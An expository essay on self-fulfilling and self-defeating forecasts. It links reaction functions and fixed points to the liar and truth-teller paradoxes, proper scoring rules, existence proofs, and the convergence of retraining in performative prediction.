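# Forecasts that change what they forecast, and whether they share the structure of self-referential probability paradoxes

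## Forecasts that act on the world and sentences about their own probability

A self-affecting forecast is one whose announcement or use changes the probability of the outcome it forecasts. Machine learning researchers call this a performative prediction, and philosophers of science earlier called it a reflexive prediction. Logicians study sentences that look similar because their truth depends on their own probability or on how strongly someone believes them. In both cases, the number a person settles on helps determine whether that number is right.

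The standard example is a bank run. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told it as a parable set in 1932. The fictional Last National Bank is financially sound until a rumour of insolvency sends depositors to withdraw their money. Their queues alarm other depositors, who join them, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief, false at the outset, that prompts behaviour which makes it true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions.

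Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, split a bank run into steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws money, the withdrawal leads a second depositor to the same belief, and so on until the bank fails. Biggs also proposed that the prophecy is self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If bad loans would have ruined the bank anyway, the prophecy was not self-fulfilling, however worried the depositors were.

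Forecasts can also make themselves false. If a health agency announces that a severe epidemic is coming, people may stay at home, and the epidemic may never arrive. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", though the usual term today is "self-defeating". The Conversation's *A strange paradox* points out that sceptics can afterwards cite the mild outcome as proof that the warning was exaggerated.

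Real epidemics fit this description less neatly. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections in which demand for critical care beds far exceeded supply, and within days the British government adopted almost all of the measures the team recommended. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) point out in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the bleakest projections were conditional on the absence of such measures. Adopting the measures meant that this condition no longer held, but it did not make the projections less accurate. Only an unconditional forecast, of the form "this will happen", can defeat itself in the strict sense.

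### The reaction function

Let p be the announced probability of some event, such as a bank run, and let f(p) be the probability that the event has once p is public. The map f from announcements to resulting probabilities is the reaction function. An announced forecast is correct if it equals the probability that results from announcing it:

f(p) = p.

A forecast that solves this equation is self-consistent and is called a fixed point of f. On a graph of the resulting probability against the announced one, the solutions are the points where the curve of f meets the diagonal.

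*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this framing to the 1950s, when the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. For a private forecast, or a forecast about the comet, f is a flat line that meets the diagonal once, at the probability the event has regardless of the forecast.

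The reaction function f is specific to a forecaster and an audience, so how far it departs from a flat line depends on them as well as on the forecast. A private person who predicts a bank's collapse will probably have no effect, while the same prediction from a respected economic institute might cause a run on the bank. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen attributes the difference to how many people a prediction reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them.

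The equation can behave very differently, as three invented situations show. In the first, people grow gradually more cautious as the announced probability of an epidemic rises, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. In the second, a government closes all schools exactly when the announced probability of an epidemic is at least one half, and closure cuts the actual probability from 0.9 to 0.1. In the third, from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper's curve is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

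| Announced p | Gradual caution | School-closing rule | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If people become more cautious gradually as the announced probability rises, the only accurate forecast is 0.5. An agency that announces 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.32. If it then announces 0.32, people relax and the probability rises to about 0.61. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts of the business cycle would produce an endless series of false predictions in this way. The corrected forecasts here are also false, but they converge on 0.5, and an agency that knew how the probability depends on the announcement could announce 0.5 at once.

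The school-closing rule has no solution. Any announcement below one half leaves the schools open and the probability at 0.9, and any announcement of one half or more lowers it to 0.1. The curve therefore jumps across the diagonal without touching it. An unbroken curve must touch the diagonal to cross it, and proofs that a correct public forecast exists start from this fact.

The bank-run curve meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could publish any of these numbers and be right, although the bank's prospects would be very different in each case. The newspaper therefore can't choose among them on accuracy alone.

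A self-consistent forecast is self-fulfilling when it helps bring about the outcome that makes it correct. Announcing 0.9 for the bank is an example, because announcing 0.1 would have left a run unlikely. A weather forecast can be self-consistent without being self-fulfilling, since it does not affect the rain. A forecast is self-defeating when announcing it makes it incorrect, as with the agency's 0.8.

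### The liar and the truth-teller

The liar paradox concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then its claim is correct, so it is not true. If it is not true, then its claim is again correct, so it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), philosophers have discussed the puzzle since classical antiquity, and a related version arises when someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without noticing that the blackboard is the one in room 101.

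The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true." We can assume it is true or assume it is false without contradiction, so it is not paradoxical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference. It is still odd, because nothing seems to settle whether it is true or false.

If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "not true", the liar and the truth-teller each have a reaction function. For the liar, assuming 1 leads to 0 and assuming 0 leads to 1, so neither value reproduces itself. For the truth-teller, assuming either value leads back to that same value.

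The probabilistic versions replace truth with credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certain that something is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives an everyday case of the probabilistic liar, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence. She will be promoted exactly if her credence that she will be is below one half. If her credence is 0.3, she is certain to be promoted, so 0.3 is far too low. If it is 0.8, she is certain not to be promoted. This is the school-closing rule with probabilities of 1 and 0 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, and again no credence matches the probability it produces. In the linguistic version, a sentence is true exactly when its own probability is below one half. Bowen (2021),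 in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, traces the problem to credences that can themselves act as evidence about the proposition believed.

For the opposite case, Campbell-Moore borrows a story about a yoga pupil. The pupil's reliable teacher explains that self-doubt is the only obstacle to a handstand, and that the pupil will manage it if and only if their credence that they will is at least one half. The pupil will therefore be right whether they are certain of success or certain of failure. As with the bank run, more than one probability would be correct if adopted, and which one turns out to be correct depends on which the pupil adopts.

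Campbell-Moore calls this kind of threshold sentence a "truthteller". Here, "probabilistic truth-teller" means a related claim whose chance equals whatever credence a person places in it, so that f(p) = p for every p. Any credence fits this claim, whether 0, 0.37 or 1, whereas only 0 and 1 fit in the handstand case.

### Measuring error and measuring influence

Many forecasts concern more than two outcomes. A bank might survive, merge with a rival or fail, and a forecaster might give these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Together, these probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. For such forecasts, the reaction function takes one distribution and returns another.

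Most automated forecasts come from machine-learning models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its average loss on a body of data as low as possible, where the loss measures how wrong the model's prediction was on one example. Conditions change, so operators periodically retrain their models on newer data. If people have been acting on a model's output in the meantime, the model has caused some of the changes in that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform that displays a video prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. Traffic predictions can have the opposite effect, when drivers crowd onto a road that a service predicts will be clear.

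A model that affects its own data can be good in two senses. A performatively stable model minimises loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is the counterpart of a self-consistent forecast. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data that its own deployment would produce. The two can differ because a model can lower its loss by making people more predictable as well as by predicting them better.

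For forecasts in the form of probabilities, a common measure of error is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who really believes that the probability is 0.7 expects an average penalty of

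0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Reporting 0.8 instead would give an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, and reporting 0.6 would also give 0.22. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q, meaning that they report what they believe.

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score. One example is paying the forecaster 1 minus the Brier penalty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an early statement of the condition this property depends on, John McCarthy's 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. In the formula above, q has to stay fixed while the forecaster considers different values of p. When q is f(p), the second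 term changes with the report too, and a forecaster may gain by steering events. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward such manipulation.

To find out whether a forecast has any influence, one has to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Imagine a newspaper whose forecasts depositors never read, but whose banking correspondent is very good. Of every hundred banks to which it gives a 0.9 probability of a run, ninety suffer one. Now suppose that a printer's error puts 0.9 beside a bank picked at random. Nobody reads it, and that bank's probability of a run stays at, say, 0.02. In the notation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

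P(run | forecast = 0.9) = 0.9, but P(run | do(forecast = 0.9)) = 0.02.

The first expression describes the banks that the newspaper chose to rate at 0.9. The second, which contains do(), describes what happens when someone sets the forecast to 0.9 regardless of the bank's condition. For a public forecast, the reaction function f(p) is the second kind of quantity, the probability of the outcome given do(forecast = p). A long record of accurate forecasts cannot reveal f(p), because the record looks the same whether the forecasts tracked events or caused them.

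Experimenters can assign forecasts at random. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* recounts a well-known case from 1968, in which the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at one school that certain pupils would soon "bloom" intellectually. They had picked those pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. The random selection was meant to isolate the effect of the forecast from that of the pupils' ability.

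### A shared equation or a shared structure

The equation f(p) = p has no solution for Alice's promotion and the school-closing rule, and several for the handstand and the bank run. Any theorem about the equation applies to all four cases. For the cases to share a structure as well, the same features would have to cause the difficulty in each, and a remedy for one would have to make sense for the others. The encyclopedia's entry on self-reference makes this stronger kind of claim about the paradoxes of truth, sets and knowledge, which it describes as sharing "the same underlying structure". It is much less clear whether public forecasts share that structure.

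One reason for doubt is that the bank's reaction function describes how people behave, and people can change it. If a government guarantees deposits, savers have less reason to run and the curve flattens. If the newspaper keeps its forecast private, the curve becomes completely flat. A sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below one half gets its reaction function from its meaning, so neither a guarantee nor secrecy would change it. Alice's case falls between the two. Her credence affects her promotion through her manner and her boss's reaction to it, so a new boss would solve her problem, but while the old one stays, her predicament has the same form as the sentence's.

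Sentences with a similar form can mislead because they may need different assumptions to produce a contradiction. Campbell-Moore describes the resemblance between the plain liar and the probabilistic liar as, at first glance, syntactic. The plain liar produces a contradiction from very basic assumptions about truth, while the probabilistic liar needs further principles, such as that a rational person is certain of what their own credences are. A forecaster facing the school-closing rule runs into difficulty without any such principle, because the government reads the forecast and acts on it.

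## When a correct public forecast exists

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, believed that nobody could reliably forecast an economy in public. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning, a forecast published with enough authority and reach leads people to buy, sell and invest differently, which changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Morgenstern therefore doubted that the new statistical methods of the 1920s, which excited many of his colleagues, could solve this problem.

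In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, the philosopher Karl Popper recalls using the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, and his parents' attempt to prevent the killing leads to it. For a time Popper thought the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences. He gave up the idea because expectations often help bring about what people expect in biology too, even in molecular biology. The myth shows a gap in Morgenstern's argument, since the oracle influenced events and was still right.

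In 1954 two papers addressed this gap by examining whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction in advance and publish a number that the reaction would make true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

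A correct public prediction may have to differ from a correct private one. Suppose that wheat sells for 12 − 0.5E dollars a bushel, where E is the price that farmers expect when they sow. A higher expected price leads them to plant more, which lowers the actual price. Without a public forecast, farmers expect last year's price of 6 dollars, so the price will be 9. A ministry that privately predicts 9 is right. If it publishes 9 and the farmers believe it, they plant more and the price falls to 7.50. But if it publishes 8 and they believe it, the price will be 12 − 4 = 8, so the public prediction is correct.

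Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to make a correct public forecast, the forecaster must know every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. If the wheat farmers expect the average of the published price and last year's 6 dollars, the correct public forecast is 8.40. If the ministry wrongly assumed that they would fully believe the forecast and published 8, the price would be 8.50.

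### The existence proof

For a single probability, the proof that a correct public forecast exists is short. Assume that the reaction function f is continuous, which means roughly that its curve has no jumps. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the resulting probability exceeds the announced one. Since f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so

g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0.

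If g is zero at either end, then 0 or 1 is a correct forecast. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Because g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is zero somewhere in between, and at that point f(p) = p. Simon's version of the argument is geometric. Any continuous curve inside a square from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal.

With three outcomes instead of two, the possible forecasts form a triangle whose corners represent certainty in each outcome. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The triangle and its counterparts for any finite number of outcomes meet these conditions, so a continuous reaction function always has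 a self-consistent forecast.

The theorem guarantees only that a correct forecast exists. There may be several, the theorem provides no practical way to find one, and a correct forecast may be a bad one to publish. The theorem also requires more than continuity. If a price always ends up one dollar above the published figure, the reaction is continuous, but no forecast is correct because prices have no upper limit. If a pollster may only name the winner, the set of possible forecasts is two separate points, which is not convex, and no forecast is correct if voters always elect the candidate the pollster didn't name.

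Some reaction functions with jumps also have a correct forecast. A curve can only get from above the diagonal to below it without touching it by jumping downwards. If a higher forecast never lowers the probability of the event, as with a bank run, the curve has no downward jumps and must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a correct forecast. A correct forecast may not exist when warnings reduce the risk they describe, because the curve can then jump downwards past the diagonal.

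### An epidemic warning with a threshold

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* contains a stylised example of such a warning. A forecaster announces the probability p that there will be many Covid-19 cases. If p > 1/2, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few cases, so f(p) = 0. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many, so f(p) = 1. As with the school-closing rule, the curve jumps across the diagonal and no forecast is correct. The paper calls this the prophet's dilemma and proposes forecasting the cases separately for each policy.

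Now let the policymakers respond less abruptly:

f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(k(p − 1/2))).

The number k controls how sharply the probability of many cases falls as the forecast rises past one half. With k = 10, a forecast of 0.4 leads to a probability of 0.73, and a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.27. As k grows, the curve approaches the original step. At p = 1/2 the exponent is zero, so f(1/2) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a forecast of one half is correct for every finite k. It is the only correct forecast because the curve falls while the diagonal rises, so the two cross only once.

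If the risk changes continuously with the published forecast, some forecast will be accurate, even when high numbers lower the risk and low numbers raise it. A reader made this point beneath the blog essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which says that some forecasts of this kind can't be accurate and compares them to shots at a target that moves whenever the forecaster fires. The reader called the accurate answer "stable", but that word can also suggest that a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast will reach it, which its existence doesn't guarantee.

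### Finding the correct forecast

Suppose that a health agency doesn't know f. Each month it sees what probability its last announcement produced and announces that number next. The slope of the curve at p = 1/2 is −k/4, so if an announcement near one half is wrong by a small amount e, the next one is wrong by about −(k/4)e. The minus sign means that the announcements alternate between too high and too low. Small errors grow if k is above 4, but if k is below 4 they shrink, and the announcements approach one half from any starting point.

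| Announcement | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.603 | 0.818 |
| 6 | 0.423 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.557 | 0.990 |
| 8 | 0.457 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.532 | 0.993 |

With k = 3, the agency's announcements start far from the correct forecast but converge on it. With k = 10, they start only 0.01 away, but the slope is −2.5, so each early error is about two and a half times the one before. The announcements settle into a two-step cycle between about 0.007 and 0.993, so the agency alternately calls an epidemic almost impossible and almost certain, and is wrong every time. This closely resembles the endless series of false predictions that Morgenstern feared, even though a correct forecast exists.

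The agency can escape the cycle by making smaller corrections. If it moves a quarter of the way towards the latest result each time, with k = 10, a first announcement of 0.9 is followed by 0.68, 0.55 and 0.51. In this example, the corrections converge near one half as long as the agency moves less than four sevenths of the way each time.

Palacio-Vera finds a similar pattern when members of the public revise their own expectations. In one version of the model, everyone is a "hermit", someone who does the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like a driver avoiding the busier of two roads. The share choosing each option swings back and forth for ever if hermits fully correct last period's error, but the swings die out if they correct only part of it.

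*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) offers a more general method, noting that the 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist without showing how to find them efficiently. Perdomo's forecaster doesn't know the reaction function and can only publish forecasts and record what happens. The forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that when the forecaster announces 0.3, for example, the event happens about 30% of the time. Perdomo proves that learning algorithms can achieve this efficiently, with an error that roughly halves when the number of observations quadruples. The result holds even if the reaction function has jumps, because the forecaster may choose forecasts at random. The method needs many comparable cases, which are available when doctors act on patients' predicted risk of heart disease but not when a finance ministry warns of a once-in-a-generation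 banking crisis.

### Are real reactions continuous?

A deliberate opponent can create a jump. In the blog essay's example, a friend who wants to thwart a forecast of their half-marathon time can read the forecast and then run faster or slower. A written rule can also create a jump if it requires a government to act once a forecast passes a fixed number.

A crowd usually responds to a forecast more smoothly than one person does. In Palacio-Vera's model, each person makes a yes-or-no choice and has a personal threshold, such as the share of drivers expected on one road that would make them take the other. If the thresholds vary, a slightly higher forecast changes only a few people's choices, so the total response in a large population is close to continuous. It isn't perfectly continuous, because people and votes come in whole numbers. But if changing a published vote total by one never changes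 the result by more than three, some whole-number forecast is right to within two votes, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

For a single government with a single threshold, whether a correct forecast exists depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose first that the threshold varies from one occasion to the next, perhaps because it depends on which ministers attend the meeting. Then f(p) is the probability that the threshold on that day is too high for the forecast to trigger action, and the curve is smooth if the threshold varies smoothly. The curve with k = 10 corresponds to thresholds centred on one half with a standard deviation of about 0.18. To bring k down to 4, where full corrections stop diverging, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.45, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. So with moderate variation a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster can't find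 it by making full corrections.

If the threshold is fixed but the agency doesn't know it, the public's response still has a step. The agency may reasonably believe that announcing 0.5 gives an even chance of distancing, and 0.5 may be the right forecast given what it knows. But an official who knows that the threshold is 0.6 can see that announcing 0.5 will lead to inaction and many cases. The agency also becomes less uncertain with repeated forecasts. Once it sees that 0.5 produces no action, it knows that the threshold is at least 0.5, and after enough trials it faces the prophet's dilemma again.

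An economy can also lack a correct public forecast without any official rule or deliberate opponent. Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events*. In that model, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The 1954 proofs are valid, but an economist applying them has to show that the reaction to the forecast is continuous in the case at hand.

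Forecasters can sometimes reduce the problem by forecasting only the near future. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some did this because they expected new public health measures to have little effect on the numbers so soon. Over such a short period, f is nearly flat, so a correct forecast is easy to find.

### Correct forecasts and desirable ones

In the epidemic example with k = 10, the correct forecast of one half leaves an even chance of an epidemic. If the agency announces 0.9 instead, the probability falls to about 0.02. The announcement is badly wrong, but most people would prefer its result. According to the blog essay, climate scientists face a similar choice because they worry that forecasts which allow for society's response will weaken the concern that drives the response. But an agency that regularly exaggerates may lose its audience's trust, and then announcing 0.9 will no longer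 have the same effect.

Perdomo proves that a correct, perfectly calibrated forecast can even have the largest expected squared error, or Brier penalty, of any available forecast. For example, a party might go ahead if its published probability is above one half, be called off if the probability is below one half, and depend on a coin toss at exactly one half. A forecast of 0.5 is correct and has an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 0.6 is incorrect because it makes the party certain, yet its penalty is only 0.4² = 0.16. Every forecast other than 0.5 has a lower penalty because it settles whether the party will happen.

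## Stable points of a model retrained on data it has influenced

Operators who periodically retrain a machine-learning model correct it much as the health agency corrected its epidemic warnings. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked when retraining settles on a model that needs no further correction. Their paper started the field of the same name.

The framework represents a model by its parameters, θ. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appears after that model is deployed. A distribution map covers more than a reaction function for a single probability, because a model can change people's features as well as their outcomes. If a bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants who learn that the model counts open credit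 lines may also close a few before they apply. The framework assumes that D stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed in between.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Retraining pursues a different goal, because the operator takes the current data as given and looks for the model that fits it best. Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ). Repeated risk minimisation, the paper's name for idealised retraining, deploys θ, then G(θ), then G(G(θ)), and so on. A performatively stable model satisfies

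G(θ) = θ,

which is the equation for a self-consistent forecast with G in place of f.

### A coin whose bias depends on the prediction

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θx, and the actual probability is

1/2 + μx + εθx.

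Here μ is the coin's bias apart from the prediction's influence, and ε is the strength of that influence. On a video platform, x could record whether a viewer usually likes a genre, and heads could mean that the viewer watches the video.

Suppose that the loss is the squared error and that μ and ε are both 0.2. After someone deploys θ, the model that best fits the new data is G(θ) = μ + εθ. An operator who starts with θ = 0 therefore retrains to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. To find the optimum, one has to let the data change with the model. The performative risk works out as

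PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| When x = +1 | Stable model (θ = 0.25) | Optimal model (θ = 0.333) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of heads | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| Actual probability of heads | 0.750 | 0.767 |
| Penalty for the gap between them | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Penalty from the coin's remaining randomness | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

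The stable model's prediction matches the bias of the coin it produces, but the optimal model's does not. The optimal model still has a lower loss because its more extreme prediction pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the tosses easier to predict. Compared with the stable model, it raises the first term of the expected Brier penalty, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), by 0.0044 and lowers the second by 0.0086.

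If predictions are self-defeating, the optimal model's predictions are closer to even odds than the stable model's, because a more extreme prediction would bring the coin itself closer to even odds and make it harder to predict. With ε = −0.2, the stable point is about 0.167 and the optimum about 0.143.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the existing data "learning" and moving the data "steering". An operator who only learns can't discover the advantage of steering, because on the data the stable model produces, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data contain no evidence against the model in use. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining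 it on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes, but to check whether it is optimal, the operator would have to know how every other model would do on the data it would itself produce.

### When retraining converges

Retraining converges in the coin example because it shrinks the differences between models. Two models whose parameters differ by 0.1 differ by only 0.02 after retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining shrinks differences in this way whenever the model's influence on the data is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their condition uses three constants.

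- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. The paper measures this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If the parameters change by a distance r, the data may move by at most εr.
- The strong convexity γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards. The slope of the loss has to grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the lowest point.
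- The smoothness β limits how much the data affect that slope. Moving a data point by one unit may change the slope by at most β.

The theorem states that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most

ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is 0.5, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable point. If ρ is 0.99, the same improvement can take almost 690 rounds.

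The proof shows that retraining any two models, θ and φ, brings them closer together. With a single parameter, the proof is as follows.

1. On the data D(φ), the average loss is lowest at G(φ), so its slope there is zero.
2. Keep the model G(φ) but switch to the data D(θ). The data move by at most ε|θ − φ|, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The slope at G(φ) is therefore now at most εβ|θ − φ| in size.
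3. On D(θ), the average loss is lowest at G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(φ) is at least γ|G(θ) − G(φ)| in size.
4. Together, these bounds give γ|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ εβ|θ − φ|, and dividing by γ gives |G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ ρ|θ − φ|.

The same argument works for many parameters, using distances between vectors. If ρ is below 1, G is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem applies. Each retraining changes the model by at most ρ times the previous change, so the changes add up to a finite distance and the models approach a limit. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and bring them closer together.

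The same condition applies to the health agency's corrections. For a single probability under squared error, β and γ are equal. The steepest slope of the agency's reaction curve is k/4, so ε = k/4. The theorem then requires k < 4, the same threshold at which full corrections stopped converging.

Weak influence also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. If ε is so near its limit that retraining converges slowly, this bound may be too loose to be very useful.

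### What goes wrong without each condition

The paper gives a counterexample for each condition. In the one for strong convexity, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is βyθ, and the outcome is y = εθ. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. A positive θ produces a positive y, so retraining gives θ = −1. That produces a negative y, so the next retraining gives θ = 1, and θ keeps alternating between the two. The stable point is 0, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point, however small ε is.

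A strongly convex loss can still cause similar jumps if it has a kink, because a tiny change in the data can abruptly change its slope. In the paper's example with ε = 0.1, the model alternates between 2 and −5.

Even when the loss is well behaved, retraining can fail to converge if the model influences the data too strongly. Let the loss be (y − θ)² and the outcome y = 1 + εθ, so that retraining turns θ into 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, the models converge to 2. With ε = 1, each model is one unit higher than the last and no stable point exists. With ε = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, and each model is further from the stable point than the last.

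If a small change in θ can make the data jump, ε has no finite value. In the example of Alice's promotion, the outcome is 0 when θ is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. An optimal model still exists, and it predicts 0.5. The outcome is then certain to be 0, but every other prediction has a larger squared error.

These examples show that the conditions can't be relaxed for every problem, but a particular model may still converge outside them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using 18,357 records from a real credit dataset. The applicants could adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky, while their actual chance of default stayed the same. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and failed to converge when they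 adjusted a lot. The researchers also tested a version that takes one small step towards the best-fitting model each time. It converged in the settings where applicants adjusted less, even though none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that version. The applicants' reactions were simulated, so the results can't show how strongly people respond to a bank's model.

Researchers still rely on the condition ρ < 1. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses it in its account of retraining, with loans as an example. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) relaxes it for cases where the model causes only part of the change in the data. If a share α of the change has other causes, the factor falls to (1 − α)ρ. But the outside changes also move the stable point, so retraining may follow it without ever reaching it.

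### Strong influence and a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model's influence is large but part of the target does not depend on the model. In the paper's example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Suppose the average watch time for a video is

a × s + b × h,

where s is the video's quality, h is the model's prediction, and a and b are the strengths of their effects. The prediction matters because the platform displays videos with a high h more prominently. Hardt calls the quality term a stable signal.

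Ordinary retraining under squared error replaces h with as + bh, which converges if b is between −1 and 1. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the influence is nine times as strong as the signal, but ordinary retraining still converges because b is below 1. The predictions approach s, and each round removes a tenth of the remaining error.

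More surprisingly, Hardt gets retraining to converge for larger values of b by adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. Engineers usually use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it limits the feedback. Each retraining now replaces h with (as + bh)/(1 + δ), so the process converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ.

For example, suppose video A has quality 2 and video B has quality 1, but the first model wrongly predicts 0 minutes for A and 5 for B. Let a = 1 and b = 3.

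| Rounds of retraining | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 4 | B, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 49 | 0.64 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 26 | 148 | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 80 | 445 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 242 | 1,336 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow without bound and the original mistake persists. When the penalty is added, the better video overtakes the worse one by the fifth round, and the predictions approach 1 and 0.5.

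The final penalised model then ranks the videos correctly, but its predictions are too low. When it predicts 1 minute for A, visitors watch for 2 + 3 = 5 minutes. In general the predictions are too low by a factor of 1 + δ, so the model is not stable under the original loss. The only model that is stable under that loss predicts −1 minute for A and −0.5 for B. It ranks the videos in the wrong order, and watch times cannot be negative. For a platform that only needs a ranking, the penalised model is clearly better.

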